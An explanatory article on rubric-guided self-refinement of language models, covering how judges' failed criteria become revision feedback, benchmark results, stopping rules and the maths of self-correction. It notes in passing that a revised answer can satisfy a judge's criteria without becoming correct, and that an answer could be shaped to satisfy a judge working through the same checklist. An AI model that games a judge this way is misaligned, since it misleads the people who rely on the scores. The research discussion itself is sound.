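# Rubric-guided self-refinement: how models revise against failed criteria, and whether their answers become more correct

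## What rubric-guided self-refinement is

Rubric-guided self-refinement is a method for improving a language model's first draft of an answer. A judge checks the draft against a list of explicit criteria. The model then receives the criteria that the draft failed and writes a new draft. The cycle can run once or several times. The method involves no retraining, so any improvement has to come from what the model reads before it writes again.

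An essay question from the California bar exam can serve as an example. Steve contracts to sell Belle a lakeside parcel for 400,000 dollars. The sale includes five old oak trees and a right of way to the access road, but the contract gives the road the wrong name. Tim then offers 550,000 dollars. Steve backs out of the deal with Belle and plans to fell the oaks. The candidate has to say what remedies Belle can seek. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *REFINEBENCH*, a benchmark of 1,000 difficult problems from 11 fields, attach fifteen yes/no criteria to this question. Four of them, shortened, are:

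1. The answer explains the requirements for an injunction and applies them to Belle.
2. The answer discusses specific performance, a court order that Steve go through with the sale.
3. The answer discusses reformation, a court's correction of the road name in the contract.
4. The answer discusses expectation damages, the gap between the contract price and the market value.

Suppose a model's draft argues well for an injunction and for specific performance, adds that Belle could otherwise claim some compensation, and never mentions the misnamed road. The judge marks items 1 and 2 as met and items 3 and 4 as failed. The model gets the failed items back as instructions. Its second draft keeps the earlier argument, explains that a court can correct the road name because both parties meant the road beside the land, and puts the damages at $150,000, Tim's offer minus the contract price. The judge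 now marks all four items as met.

### Rubrics, judges and scores

The list of criteria is the rubric, which many papers call a checklist. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, requires a rubric's criteria to be written in plain words, explicitly organised, divided into independent units, and separately checkable. Independence matters even more for revision than for grading. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, rules out criteria that combine citing a provision with the conditions for applying it and its application to the facts. A judge can still fail a combined criterion, but that result doesn't show the model which of the three parts to fix.

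The judge may be a person or a program, but in most recent work it is a language model. In *REFINEBENCH*, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reads the question, the answer and the checklist, and returns only a yes or no for each item. Other systems use graded scores. The judge in *CriticGen* (2026) scores each criterion from 0 to 5, and someone then has to decide which scores count as a failure.

The rubric score combines the verdicts into one number. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a weighted average:

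$$\text{rubric score} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $k$ is the number of criteria, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. With equal weights, the first draft on Belle's remedies scores 2 out of 4, or 50%. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0 and important ones 0.7. If items 1 and 2 are essential and items 3 and 4 important, the same draft scores 2.0 out of 3.4, or 59%.

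Some rubrics also give negative weights to things that a good answer avoids. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of real medical questions, rewards an answer that identifies norovirus as the likely cause of an illness and penalises one that wrongly suggests antibiotics for a viral infection. The score is the sum of the weights of all the criteria that the answer satisfies, divided by the sum of the positive weights alone and clipped to the range from 0 to 1. For the purposes of revision, a draft fails a negative criterion when it does the thing described.

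Clipping can hide a useful revision. Under a rubric with only those two criteria, weighted +10 and −8, a draft that misses the cause and recommends antibiotics scores −0.8, which clipping raises to 0. A second draft that drops the antibiotics gives the patient safer advice, but it also scores 0 because it still misses the cause.

The full-pass rate is the share of answers that meet every criterion in their rubric. It is much harsher than the average rubric score, because missing one criterion counts the same as missing ten. Problems in *REFINEBENCH* have 9.9 criteria on average. If a model met each of ten criteria nine times in ten, independently, its average rubric score would be 90% but its full-pass rate would be only about 35%. Full-pass rates therefore tend to start low, and they can jump when revisions fix the last one or two unmet criteria.

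### What the model knows about its errors

The term "self-correction" covers at least three arrangements, which differ in how much information the model has about its errors when it revises. Lee and colleagues tested all three.

In plain self-correction, the model is asked to keep refining its answer without seeing any criteria, or to reply with a stop marker if it finds nothing left to refine. In a second setting, the prompt adds the full list of criteria the judge will use, but the model must still work out which ones its draft missed. In guided refinement, the model receives the criteria that its draft failed, reworded as instructions.

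Lee and colleagues call both of the first two arrangements "self-refinement", so a reader can't tell from the label alone whether a model had seen the criteria. Seeing them makes a large difference. The table gives full-pass rates, in percent, for the two models tested in all three arrangements, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct.

| Model | What the model receives | First draft | After one revision | After four revisions |
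|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nothing | 29.5 | 30.7 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The whole rubric | 29.5 | 70.7 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The failed criteria | 29.5 | 76.4 | 94.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | Nothing | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | The whole rubric | 4.7 | 45.0 | 48.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | The failed criteria | 4.7 | 43.2 | 69.7 |

After one revision, Gemini gained only about six points more when told which criteria it had failed than when shown the whole rubric, and LLaMA gained slightly less from the named failures than from the whole rubric. Most of the first gain seems to come from learning what the answer should contain rather than where the draft fell short. The gap opens in later rounds, where a guided model gets new verdicts from GPT-4.1 each time, while a model with the whole rubric rereads the same list and may stop revising. The comparison covers only two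 older models, so the exact differences are less reliable than the general pattern.

### What "self" covers

The "self" in self-refinement is also loose, since it may refer to the writing, the judging, or both. In the guided runs on *REFINEBENCH*, the model under test rewrites its own answer, but GPT-4.1 judges it. The rubric also comes from outside the model. Most problems came with only a reference answer, from which language models drafted criteria that the researchers then corrected by hand. In *CriticGen*, a single model scores the answer on a criterion, gives a reason, proposes an edit and writes the improved answer. *ProgCo* (2025) describes a method, introduced by Cook and colleagues in 2024, in which the model also writes its own checklist for the task, tests its answer against each point, and uses the unmet points as feedback.

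Experiments with an outside judge test whether a model can fix faults that the judge has identified. They don't test whether the model could find those faults itself, so success in them is no evidence that it can refine its answers alone. Experiments in which one model does every step test the whole loop, but when the loop fails, it takes extra work to find out which part failed.

### From Self-Refine to rubrics

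The method descends from *SELF-REFINE*. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) gave a single model three prompts: to write a draft, to criticise it, and to rewrite it using the criticism. The model went through up to four rounds, with its earlier drafts and criticisms kept in its context. They tested this on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The gains from refinement depended on the type of task. When GPT-4 had to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given concepts, its coverage of them rose from 15% to 45%. The share of programs it sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. In dialogue, an automatic judge preferred the refined reply to the single-pass reply in 74.6% of cases. Scores on grade-school mathematics barely changed: GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own mathematics was that everything looked good. The gains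 were larger, with GPT-3.5 reaching 68.9%, when the experimenters used the known correct answer to decide which solutions to revise, but a user who needs the answer does not have that information.

Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 cases, from mathematics and code optimisation, in which refinement had not helped. The criticism put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The model misapplied a good suggestion in only 6%. The sample is small and the models are old, but the results give a reason to improve the criticism before trying to improve the rewriting.

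For dialogue, the criticism already resembled a rubric. The model marked each reply out of three on ten named qualities, including relevance, informativeness, safety and fluency. In one demonstration, a bland reply to someone who enjoys table tennis got 20 points out of 30, with one out of three for informativeness, and the rewritten reply suggested beginner tutorials. The automatic judge and the human raters compared the final replies on the same ten qualities that had guided the revision, which limits what the set-up can prove. The qualities were also the same for every conversation, so none of them could catch an error about a particular subject. Gunjal and colleagues later found a similar limit when they used rubrics in training. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than criteria written for each question, which they attributed to the generic list missing requirements and common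 mistakes.

Criteria written for each question became popular because many useful tasks lack a single checkable answer. A program can check a number against the right answer or run code against tests, but it cannot grade medical advice, a law essay or a research report this way, because many different answers are acceptable and an answer can be good in one respect and dangerous in another. The older substitutes all have known weaknesses. Yan and colleagues object that multiple-choice questions suit open-ended clinical work poorly, and that counting words shared with a reference answer misses clinical correctness. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark for law and finance, find rankings by user preference too coarse and noisy to show what a model does badly. Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models trained on preferences tend to respond to length and formatting.

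Experts have since written rubrics on a large scale. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 medical conversations in HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark. For *PRBench*, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks with 19,356 criteria. *LexRubric* assigned three legal experts to each question, at roughly $44 to $74 per expert. This expense helps explain why many projects have a model draft the criteria from a reference answer. In *REFINEBENCH*, domain experts with doctorates checked 854 criteria produced this way and judged 96.1% of them appropriate.

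Most of these rubrics were built for grading or training, but they suit revision because a failed criterion describes something to add, remove or change, which a score of 59% does not. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026) applies this to agents that search the web and write long cited reports, turning patterns of met and unmet criteria into feedback for the next version. *RubricRefine* (2026) directly compares rubric checks with the older method, Self-Refine, on tasks where a model writes code that calls software tools. Checks against a task-specific rubric beat Self-Refine's free-form criticism for every model tested. The advantage disappeared on a benchmark made up mostly of single-step tasks, and it reversed when the tool documentation behind the rubric was wrong.

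As that reversal suggests, the whole approach is hard to judge because a revision can meet the criteria that the draft failed without becoming more correct. In Belle's case, a second draft could add a paragraph on reformation which states that the parol evidence rule, a limit on using evidence from outside a written contract, prevents the court from correcting the road name. A judge could reasonably mark item 3 as met because the draft now discusses reformation. But the draft would misstate the law, since the reference answer explains that the rule does not apply to reformation.

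The original rubric and judge can show whether a revised answer meets the criteria it had failed, but showing that the answer is more correct requires other evidence, such as a known right answer or an expert's reading of the whole draft. In guided refinement, *REFINEBENCH* uses the same judge and checklist for both the feedback and the final score. Gemini's rise from 29.5% to 94.7% is therefore strong evidence that the model can satisfy criteria once it is given them, but much weaker evidence that its answers became correct.

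## How a failed criterion becomes a revision instruction

To turn a judge's verdicts into instructions for the revising model, researchers have to decide which failures to pass on, how much to say about each, and how much of the draft the model may change. They have made these choices in very different ways and have rarely tested them against each other.

### The loop, step by step

The loop needs a task, a rubric, a model that writes, a judge and a limit on the number of drafts. In the table, $y_t$ is draft $t$, $F_t$ is the set of failed criteria chosen for feedback, and $f_t$ is the feedback message.

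| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The task | The first draft, $y_1$ |
| Judge | The task, the draft $y_t$ and every criterion in the rubric | A verdict or score for each criterion, sometimes with a reason |
| Select | The verdicts | The failures to act on, $F_t$ |
| Word the feedback | $F_t$, plus the judge's reasons or the met criteria in some systems | A message, $f_t$ |
| Revise | The task, $y_t$ and $f_t$ | The next draft, $y_{t+1}$ |
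| Judge again | The task, $y_{t+1}$ and the whole rubric | New verdicts |
| Stop or repeat | The new verdicts and the number of drafts so far | A final answer, or a return to the selection step |

Selection depends on what counts as a failure. In *REFINEBENCH*, a criterion fails if the judge answers "no". *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Mr Dre, a test suite for web research agents. Its judge scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. Any criterion that isn't fully covered can go back to the agent, so a half-covered one counts as a failure.

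On a criterion with a negative weight, a score of 1 means that the fault is present. The Mr Dre judge sometimes gave a 1 to reports that had avoided the fault. That mistake would make the agent try to remove something that isn't there, so Chen and colleagues added a reminder to the judge's prompt.

The second round of judging has to cover the whole rubric, because a judge that checked only the criteria named in the feedback would not detect whether the revision had made the answer worse on the others.

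Systems also differ in how much history the model is given. In Mr Dre, the agent's input includes all its earlier drafts and every earlier message. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, the input includes only the task, the latest report and the latest feedback, so the agent cannot look back at a request from two rounds ago.

### Four ways to word the feedback

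Lee and colleagues barely change the wording of a failed criterion. Their checklist items are questions that begin "Does the response", and a simple rule turns each failed one into a statement that begins "The response should". The model receives these statements under a one-line request to refine its previous answer. The instruction includes no reasons from the judge, only what the criterion's writer put into it. This is usually a step or an idea the answer needs, but one item on an ecology problem lists the three correct options, so the instruction gives away the answer.

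In Mr Dre, the judge must justify each score in two or three sentences. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, receives the question, the failed criterion, its weight, its score and the justification, and writes a one- or two-sentence revision request in the voice of a user talking to a collaborator. It isn't given the report, so it depends on the judge's justification for any details about the draft.

The requests are chatty but specific. One combines thanks to the agent for covering a particular gene pathway with a request to add the same protein's effect on other genes, including two named ones. Two of the researchers checked 50 such requests and rated all of them natural, 98% actionable and 92% specific to the draft. Those ratings show that the requests resemble what a user might write, which was the aim, but they don't measure whether a model revises better from a request than from the bare criterion.

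Research Gap Inference, the method behind the process-level feedback, uses patterns of verdicts to infer how the agent did its research. A model groups related passes and failures by topic, and the passes help explain the failures. If a report met a broad criterion on a topic but failed the detailed ones, the agent probably found the topic but researched it too thinly. If the report failed all of them, the agent may have missed the topic. The method treats failures on citation criteria only as clues, for instance that the agent relied on poor sources. It ignores criteria about presentation, which reveal little about the research.

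The same model then writes advice on two or three themes. It is instructed not to give figures, name papers or laws, or state the correct answer. For a report on deepfake detection, it advised the agent to find the primary legislative texts and work from their specific provisions, but it did not name any law.

By contrast, *CriticGen* gives the most specific feedback, which includes both an edit and the rewritten answer. The paper calls the edit "executable" because it names an operation and the content to change, as in "insert a step before the final conclusion to apply the non-negativity constraint."

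An invented example shows the difference. Belle's first draft failed the criterion on expectation damages, because it said only that she could claim some compensation. The four methods might word that failure like this:

| Form of feedback | Invented wording | What the model still has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion as instruction (*REFINEBENCH*) | "The response should discuss expectation damages, the gap between the contract price and the market value." | Where the draft falls short, which figures to use, and the sum |
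| User request (Mr Dre) | "You say Belle could get some compensation, but not how much. Could you add a bit on expectation damages and what they'd come to here?" | The rule for expectation damages, the figures, and the sum |
| Advice on the process (Research Gap Inference) | "Your analysis stops at orders that force or forbid something. Go back through the facts and work out which other remedies they support, and what each would give Belle in practice." | That damages are the missing remedy, and everything that follows from it |
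| Score, reason, edit and rewrite (*CriticGen*) | "2 out of 5. The answer mentions compensation but gives no rule and no sum. After that sentence, insert the rule for expectation damages and apply it to Tim's $550,000 offer and the $400,000 price." A rewritten answer follows, with damages of $150,000. | Almost nothing |

More specific feedback leaves the model less to find, but it relies more on the judge being right. Suppose the draft worked out the damages but called them "loss of bargain", and the judge missed it. Given only the bare criterion, the model could still notice that the point is already there. The user request repeats the judge's mistake as a fact about the draft, and the edit tells the model to insert material the draft already contains.

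Advice on the process reveals the least about the answer, but it only helps if the model can find what is missing. In one task on the finances of CME Group, an exchange operator, the advice was to use quarterly filings. The agent found one quarter's cash flow but reported the other as unavailable, and the calculations that needed the missing figure failed.

None of these four projects compares its wording with the other three. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* leaves a comparison with criterion-by-criterion feedback to future work, partly because its own method also draws on the criteria a report met. The projects also use different tasks, models and judges, so their reported gains can't be used to rank the wordings. The closest thing to a controlled test is within *CriticGen*.

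### CriticGen's method and results

*CriticGen* consists of two fine-tuned models. One reads a question and a candidate answer and writes a rubric for that pair, with 8.4 criteria on average. Each criterion describes what the scores from 0 to 5 would mean for this answer. The criteria cover clarity, factual and numerical correctness, and whether the reasoning steps fit together. The other model takes the criteria one at a time and always writes the score, the reason for it and a proposed edit before the refined answer, so it has all three to work from when it starts rewriting.

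Human raters compared these tailored rubrics with a fixed list of nine criteria on 240 question-answer pairs. On a five-point scale, the tailored rubrics scored 3.97 for relevance, against 3.33 for the fixed list, and 4.24 for coverage, against 4.03. The small gain in coverage suggests that a decent generic list already covers most of the ways reasoning can fail. Tailoring seems to help mainly by focusing on the faults that matter in a given answer.

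GPT-5 wrote the training rubrics, scores, reasons, edits and refined answers for questions from five mathematics and reasoning datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored the same items independently, and the researchers kept only the items where the scores agreed. This left about 1.2 million examples for training the model that judges and rewrites answers.

In the main test, GPT-5 scored each original answer and its refined version on the same criterion. A *CriticGen* model with 7 billion parameters improved the score in 73.17% of cases, left it unchanged in 20.11% and lowered it in 6.72%. Before fine-tuning, the same model improved the score in 69.49% of cases and lowered it in 10.76%. Fine-tuning helped, but the model could already improve most answers when given a criterion. Two larger models without this training each beat the fine-tuned model on one measure. Ministral-3-14B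 improved the score in 73.79% of cases, and Qwen2.5-32B lowered it in only 4.32%.

These figures warrant caution. GPT-5 supplied the training examples and then graded the results, so part of the gain may reflect a closer fit to GPT-5's preferences. It also checked each refined answer only against the criterion that had prompted it, so a rewrite that corrected the arithmetic but dropped a necessary step could count as an improvement. *CriticGen* also produces a separate refined answer for each criterion, about eight for a typical question, and has no step for merging them.

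The trained model's gains in scoring also transferred poorly. On *CriticGen*'s own test data, fine-tuning raised the correlation between the 7-billion-parameter model's scores and the reference scores from 0.636 to 0.952. On Feedback Bench, an independently built test of scoring against custom rubrics, it rose only from 0.752 to 0.756.

The most direct evidence on wording comes from an ablation, a test that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. Researchers trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model with some of the fields missing. All versions used the same criteria.

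| What the model writes | Cases improved |
|---|---|
| Score, reason, edit and refined answer | 73.54% |
| Everything except the reason | 60.48% |
| Everything except the edit | 61.57% |
| Only the refined answer | 62.35% |

Writing both a reason and an edit before the rewrite raised the score by about 11 points over rewriting directly. Writing only one of them, whether the reason or the edit, lowered it slightly. This is surprising, because if reasons and edits each helped on their own, writing either one should have produced part of the gain.

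Without the reasons, the measured quality of the edits barely fell, from 0.775 to 0.766. This counts against the possible explanation that the model needs a reason before it can write a good edit. The ablation is decent evidence for combining a diagnosis with a specific edit, but only weak evidence of why this works. The model was also trained to write its own feedback, so a model that receives the same reason and edit from outside might respond differently.

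### How many failures to send, and what to send with them

Lee and colleagues normally send the model every failed criterion at once. In a variant, they give feedback on only a set fraction of the checklist and leave the model to work out the rest, much as a user might mention a few complaints and forget others. When they withheld feedback on half the checklist, models fixed most of the problems the feedback named but struggled with the rest.

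The main Mr Dre experiments send one randomly chosen failed criterion at a time. This shows clearly how a single request changes a report, but it is a slow way to improve the report. In ResearchRubrics, one of the three datasets Mr Dre uses, a rubric has about 26 criteria. A report that failed ten of them would need ten revisions, even if every revision worked and broke nothing. When Chen and colleagues put several failed criteria into one message, the agents still addressed nearly all of them, the reports covered more of the rubric, and the agents did less damage elsewhere. This is a good argument for sending failed criteria together, at least for long reports.

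Another choice is whether to tell the model what it got right. *REFINEBENCH* never does, even in the runs that show the model the whole checklist. In those runs, the prompt forbids structuring the answer as replies to the individual checklist questions, which would be an easy way to satisfy a judge working through the same list.

Research Gap Inference uses the met criteria to generate its advice, but the agent receives only the advice. The revision prompt adds a general instruction to retain everything in the previous report "that remains valid", but the agent has to infer what that includes.

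None of the four methods lists the criteria the model has already met and asks it to keep meeting them. This is surprising, since models often damage parts of an answer that were fine while revising it. Such a list would make the prompt longer and show the model more of the judge's rubric, but it would also specify exactly what the revision has to preserve.

### Editing the draft or writing it again

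Most of these loops have the model write a complete new draft. That matters little for a short answer, but a model rewriting a long report has many more chances to drop something from the earlier draft. The agents in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* run on LangChain Open Deep Research, an open-source system that repeats its full cycle of planning, searching and writing at every turn.

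The agents kept little of their earlier text when they revised. GPT-4.1's third report kept 1.8% of the five-word sequences in its second report and 27% of the web addresses cited there. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept 27% of the sequences and 54% of the addresses. An agent that starts over has to meet again the criteria its previous report already met. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which kept more of its text, also lost fewer of those criteria.

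Chen and colleagues tried two ways of making revisions more local. In one, GPT-4.1 reads the report and turns the user's request into an edit plan. Each entry is a deletion, an insertion or a modification. It names the section, quotes up to 18 words from the report to mark the spot, and describes what the change must include. The plan must not supply new facts, which the agent still has to find. A fixed set of rules then requires the agent to make only the listed changes.

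In the other approach, the report is revised by a separate model instead of the research agent. This model, chosen because it follows instructions well, receives the report and the request. It can run up to ten web searches and is instructed to leave the rest of the report unchanged.

Both approaches reduced the break rate, the share of previously met criteria on which the next draft does worse. After feedback on a single criterion, the break rate for OpenAI's research agent fell from 29.6% to 16.1% with the edit plan and to 10.7% with the separate reviser.

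In both approaches, the model still writes out the entire report, so the other sections stay the same only if it follows the prompt. A program that applied the listed changes to the stored text would guarantee that the other sections stayed the same, but some corrections require changes elsewhere. For example, if a revision adds a sum for Belle's damages, the conclusion may also have to change, and a strictly local edit could leave the two in conflict.

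### Who decides to stop

The model can decide for itself when to stop revising, as in the unguided runs on *REFINEBENCH*. Models in those runs usually stopped around the third or fourth draft, when most of their answers still failed at least one criterion. This rule relies on the model finding its own faults, so it is least reliable when the model misses them, which is also when the revision loop is most needed.

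The judge can decide instead, as it does in a product Anthropic sells. According to *Define outcomes*, part of the documentation for Anthropic's Claude agents, a developer writes a rubric as a text document that describes how to score each criterion. A grader checks the agent's work against the rubric and explains which criteria passed or failed, and the agent receives that explanation for its next attempt. The grader works in a separate context window so that the choices the agent made while working don't influence the verdict.

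According to DEV Community's developer guide *Claude Managed Agents Outcomes*, the grader is the same model as the writer and has the same tools. The loop ends when the answer passes grading or reaches the limit on rounds, which is three by default and 20 at most. Grading in a fresh context removes one source of bias, but two copies of a model may well miss the same errors.

Evidence from outside the model helps with that. *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a tutorial for the same product, describes a grader for research briefs that opens every cited web address and checks every quotation. A verdict that a quotation doesn't appear on the page is much better supported than an opinion about whether the brief is thorough.

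The business uses that Anthropic reports tend to rely on more subjective criteria. In Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, a writing tool called Spiral scores drafts against editorial principles and the user's voice, and returns only those that pass. Another customer, Wisedocs, checks document reviews against its internal guidelines and says the reviews now run 50% faster. The speedup doesn't show whether the reviews contain fewer mistakes.

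Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* describes a command that splits the decision to stop between two models. When Claude proposes to stop, a separate evaluator model checks whether the work meets the user's condition. If it doesn't, Claude has to continue, up to a set number of turns. Anthropic recommends unambiguous conditions, such as the number of tests passed.

The research system DuMate applies the same idea earlier in the process. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, it writes new quality criteria each time it combines its evidence and uses them to decide whether it has searched enough.

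Whoever decides, almost every loop needs a cap on rounds, because some drafts will never pass the judge's check. A sensible cap depends on what a round costs. In the guided runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro on *REFINEBENCH*, judging cost about $0.03 per problem. Chen and colleagues put the cost of a single report from OpenAI's o3 research agent at $5 to $8, so a few extra rounds that cost pennies in one setting can cost tens of dollars in another. A loop that reaches its cap must return a draft that still fails at least one criterion, but it doesn't have to return the last draft.

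## What happens when a model revises without being told what is wrong

In plain self-correction, a model rechecks its own draft without outside feedback. This is the baseline for rubric-guided refinement, because some of the improvement may come from rechecking alone rather than from the rubric. Most of the evidence comes from questions with one right answer, where a program can check the draft and the revision against an answer key.

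The best-known study found that models became less accurate when they revised without being told what was wrong. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again using the review. On a sample of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of revision and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by about one percentage point on GSM8K, and from 75.8% to 38.1% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

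Earlier studies had reported large gains on the same tests. Huang and colleagues found that those studies had used the answer key to stop revising as soon as an answer was right, so revision could never make a right answer wrong. Under that rule, GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. Without the answer key, the model had to judge for itself whether to keep its answer, and Huang and colleagues concluded that models could not do this properly.

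A net loss in correct answers doesn't show how many wrong answers a model repaired or how many right ones it spoiled. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) calculated the possible range from GPT-4's totals. The model had 191 of 200 answers right before the first revision and 183 after it. It may have repaired anywhere from none to all nine of its wrong answers, so it spoiled between 8 and 17 right ones.

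### Four transitions and a break-even point

To separate the two effects, researchers score each question before and after revision. An answer can stay right, go from right to wrong, go from wrong to right, or stay wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, reports these counts for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K:

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision |
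|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 186 | 44 |
| Wrong at first | 381 | 708 |

Revision corrected 381 of the 1,089 initially wrong answers, a recovery rate of 35.0%. It also made 44 of the 230 initially right answers wrong, a harm rate of 19.1%. Overall accuracy still rose from 17.4% to 43.0%.

Write $a$ for the initial accuracy, $r$ for the recovery rate and $h$ for the harm rate. The right answers after revision are the initially right ones that survived plus the initially wrong ones that the model repaired:

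$$a_{\text{new}} = a(1-h) + (1-a)\,r$$

Subtracting $a$ from both sides gives the change in accuracy:

$$a_{\text{new}} - a = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

The change is zero when $(1-a)\,r = a\,h$. Solving for $a$ gives the break-even initial accuracy:

$$a^{*} = \frac{r}{r+h}$$

If a model starts below $a^{*}$, revising every answer raises its accuracy. If it starts above, revising every answer lowers it.

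For Llama-3.1-8B, $a^{*}$ is 0.350 / (0.350 + 0.191), or about 65%. The model started at 17.4%, so it had far more wrong answers to fix than right answers to lose. If it had started at 90% with the same two rates, its accuracy would have changed by 0.1 × 0.350 − 0.9 × 0.191, a loss of about 13.7 points. This loss is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that both rates would stay the same at the higher starting accuracy.

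They probably wouldn't. Zhang gives the same kinds of counts for five other settings, including two more benchmarks. BoolQ asks yes/no questions about a passage, and Corr2Cause asks whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations. The break-even points below follow from those counts.

| Model and benchmark | Initial accuracy | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Break-even point | Change in points |
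|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 64.6% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92.0% | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 86.5% | −1.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 93.6% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 40.1% | 3.3% | 92.3% | +11.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 26.5% | 3.4% | 88.6% | +7.3 |

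The two Llama models recovered the same share of their errors, and the larger one's harm rate was less than a third of the smaller one's. The larger model still lost accuracy because it started at 89.3% and had few errors to recover. The models that started with higher accuracy also had much lower harm rates than Llama-3.1-8B, so Llama-3.1-8B's rates are a poor guide to what would happen to a model that starts at 90%.

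Recovery may also fall as accuracy rises. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy recovered only 16.7% of its errors, compared with 26.8% for GPT-3.5 and 29.1% for a Claude model, both of which started with lower accuracy. A strong model's remaining errors may be harder to fix. But the DeepSeek model made only six errors per hundred questions, so the estimate of its recovery rate is imprecise.

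The higher a model's initial accuracy, the smaller the share of right answers it can spoil before revision lowers its overall accuracy. According to Reitich, to break even, the recovery rate has to be three times the harm rate at an initial accuracy of 75%, and 19 times at 95%. At 95%, even a model that fixed all its errors would lose accuracy overall if it spoiled more than about one right answer in 19.

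Reitich also warns against treating the rates as fixed properties of a model. In one of the paper's experiments, Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, and broke 28 of them. It broke 100 when it also received material from a second model, Mistral, with the same programs, core instruction and tests.

The break-even point also determines where repeated revision leads, provided that the rates stay constant. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, apply the same equation round after round and get

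$$a_t = a^{*} - (1-h-r)^t\,(a^{*} - a_0)$$

where $a_0$ is the initial accuracy and $a_t$ is the accuracy after $t$ revisions. When $1-h-r$ lies between 0 and 1, as it did in their experiments, its powers shrink towards zero and accuracy approaches $a^{*}$ whatever its starting value. With Llama-3.1-8B's rates on GSM8K, the formula gives 43% after one revision, 55% after two and 60% after three, on the way to about 65%.

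Yang and colleagues found that the formula closely matched the results of five rounds of real revisions across eight models and eight datasets. When they artificially raised or lowered the initial accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same. They call $a^{*}$ an upper bound, but this is true only for models that start below it, because accuracy falls towards $a^{*}$ when a model starts above it. Their prompt asked the question again and showed the model only its latest answer, so the match may not hold for loops that keep a longer history.

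### Results for 29 models

Zhang's study is the broadest of these tests. It covers 29 open-weight models of up to 123 billion parameters on the three benchmarks, for a total of 82 model-benchmark combinations. Each model answered a question, received its answer back with an instruction to check it, and answered again.

| Benchmark | Combinations tested | Lost accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|
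| BoolQ | 28 | 20 (71%) |
| GSM8K | 28 | 10 (36%) |
| Corr2Cause | 26 | 9 (35%) |

Of the 20 BoolQ losses, 14 were under two points, but a few changes were much larger. Devstral-2-123B fell from 91.4% to 30.5%, below the 50% expected from random guessing on yes/no questions. That looks more like unreadable output or a systematic switch of answers than a failed attempt to reconsider.

Some gains may not reflect better reasoning. Three models scored exactly 84.77% on Corr2Cause with their first answers, as they would if each had given the same answer to every question. If so, a revision could raise a weaker model's score just by making it give the more common answer more often. Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7% on this benchmark, and the transition counts can't show whether it reasoned better or just answered "no" more often.

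Zhang also asked for revisions differently across the benchmarks. The main GSM8K instruction made the previous answer the default, to be changed only if the model found a concrete contradiction. The Corr2Cause instruction asked the model to correct its answer if the premises didn't justify it. In one GSM8K run, OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers before revision and the same 533 after. Its first answer stood on 1,301 of the 1,319 questions, either by the model's verdict or by the default rule. Because both the task and the revision procedure varied, the table can't isolate the effect of the task.

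To test the effect of wording, Zhang gave 11 models five instructions on BoolQ while holding their first answers fixed. A neutral instruction asked the model to check its answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two others pressed the model to keep its answer, one more strongly than the other, and two pressed it to switch. Average accuracy fell under all five instructions, but least under the neutral one. Stronger pressure to switch added more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

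This is decent evidence that the wording of a request affects how many correct answers a model abandons. It doesn't show which wording is best for other tasks, since the experiment used only BoolQ and its averages have no uncertainty intervals. Huang and colleagues had found something similar on a smaller scale when they tried three review prompts with GPT-4-Turbo. After one round, its accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell from 84.0% to between 74.5% and 81.5%, depending on the prompt.

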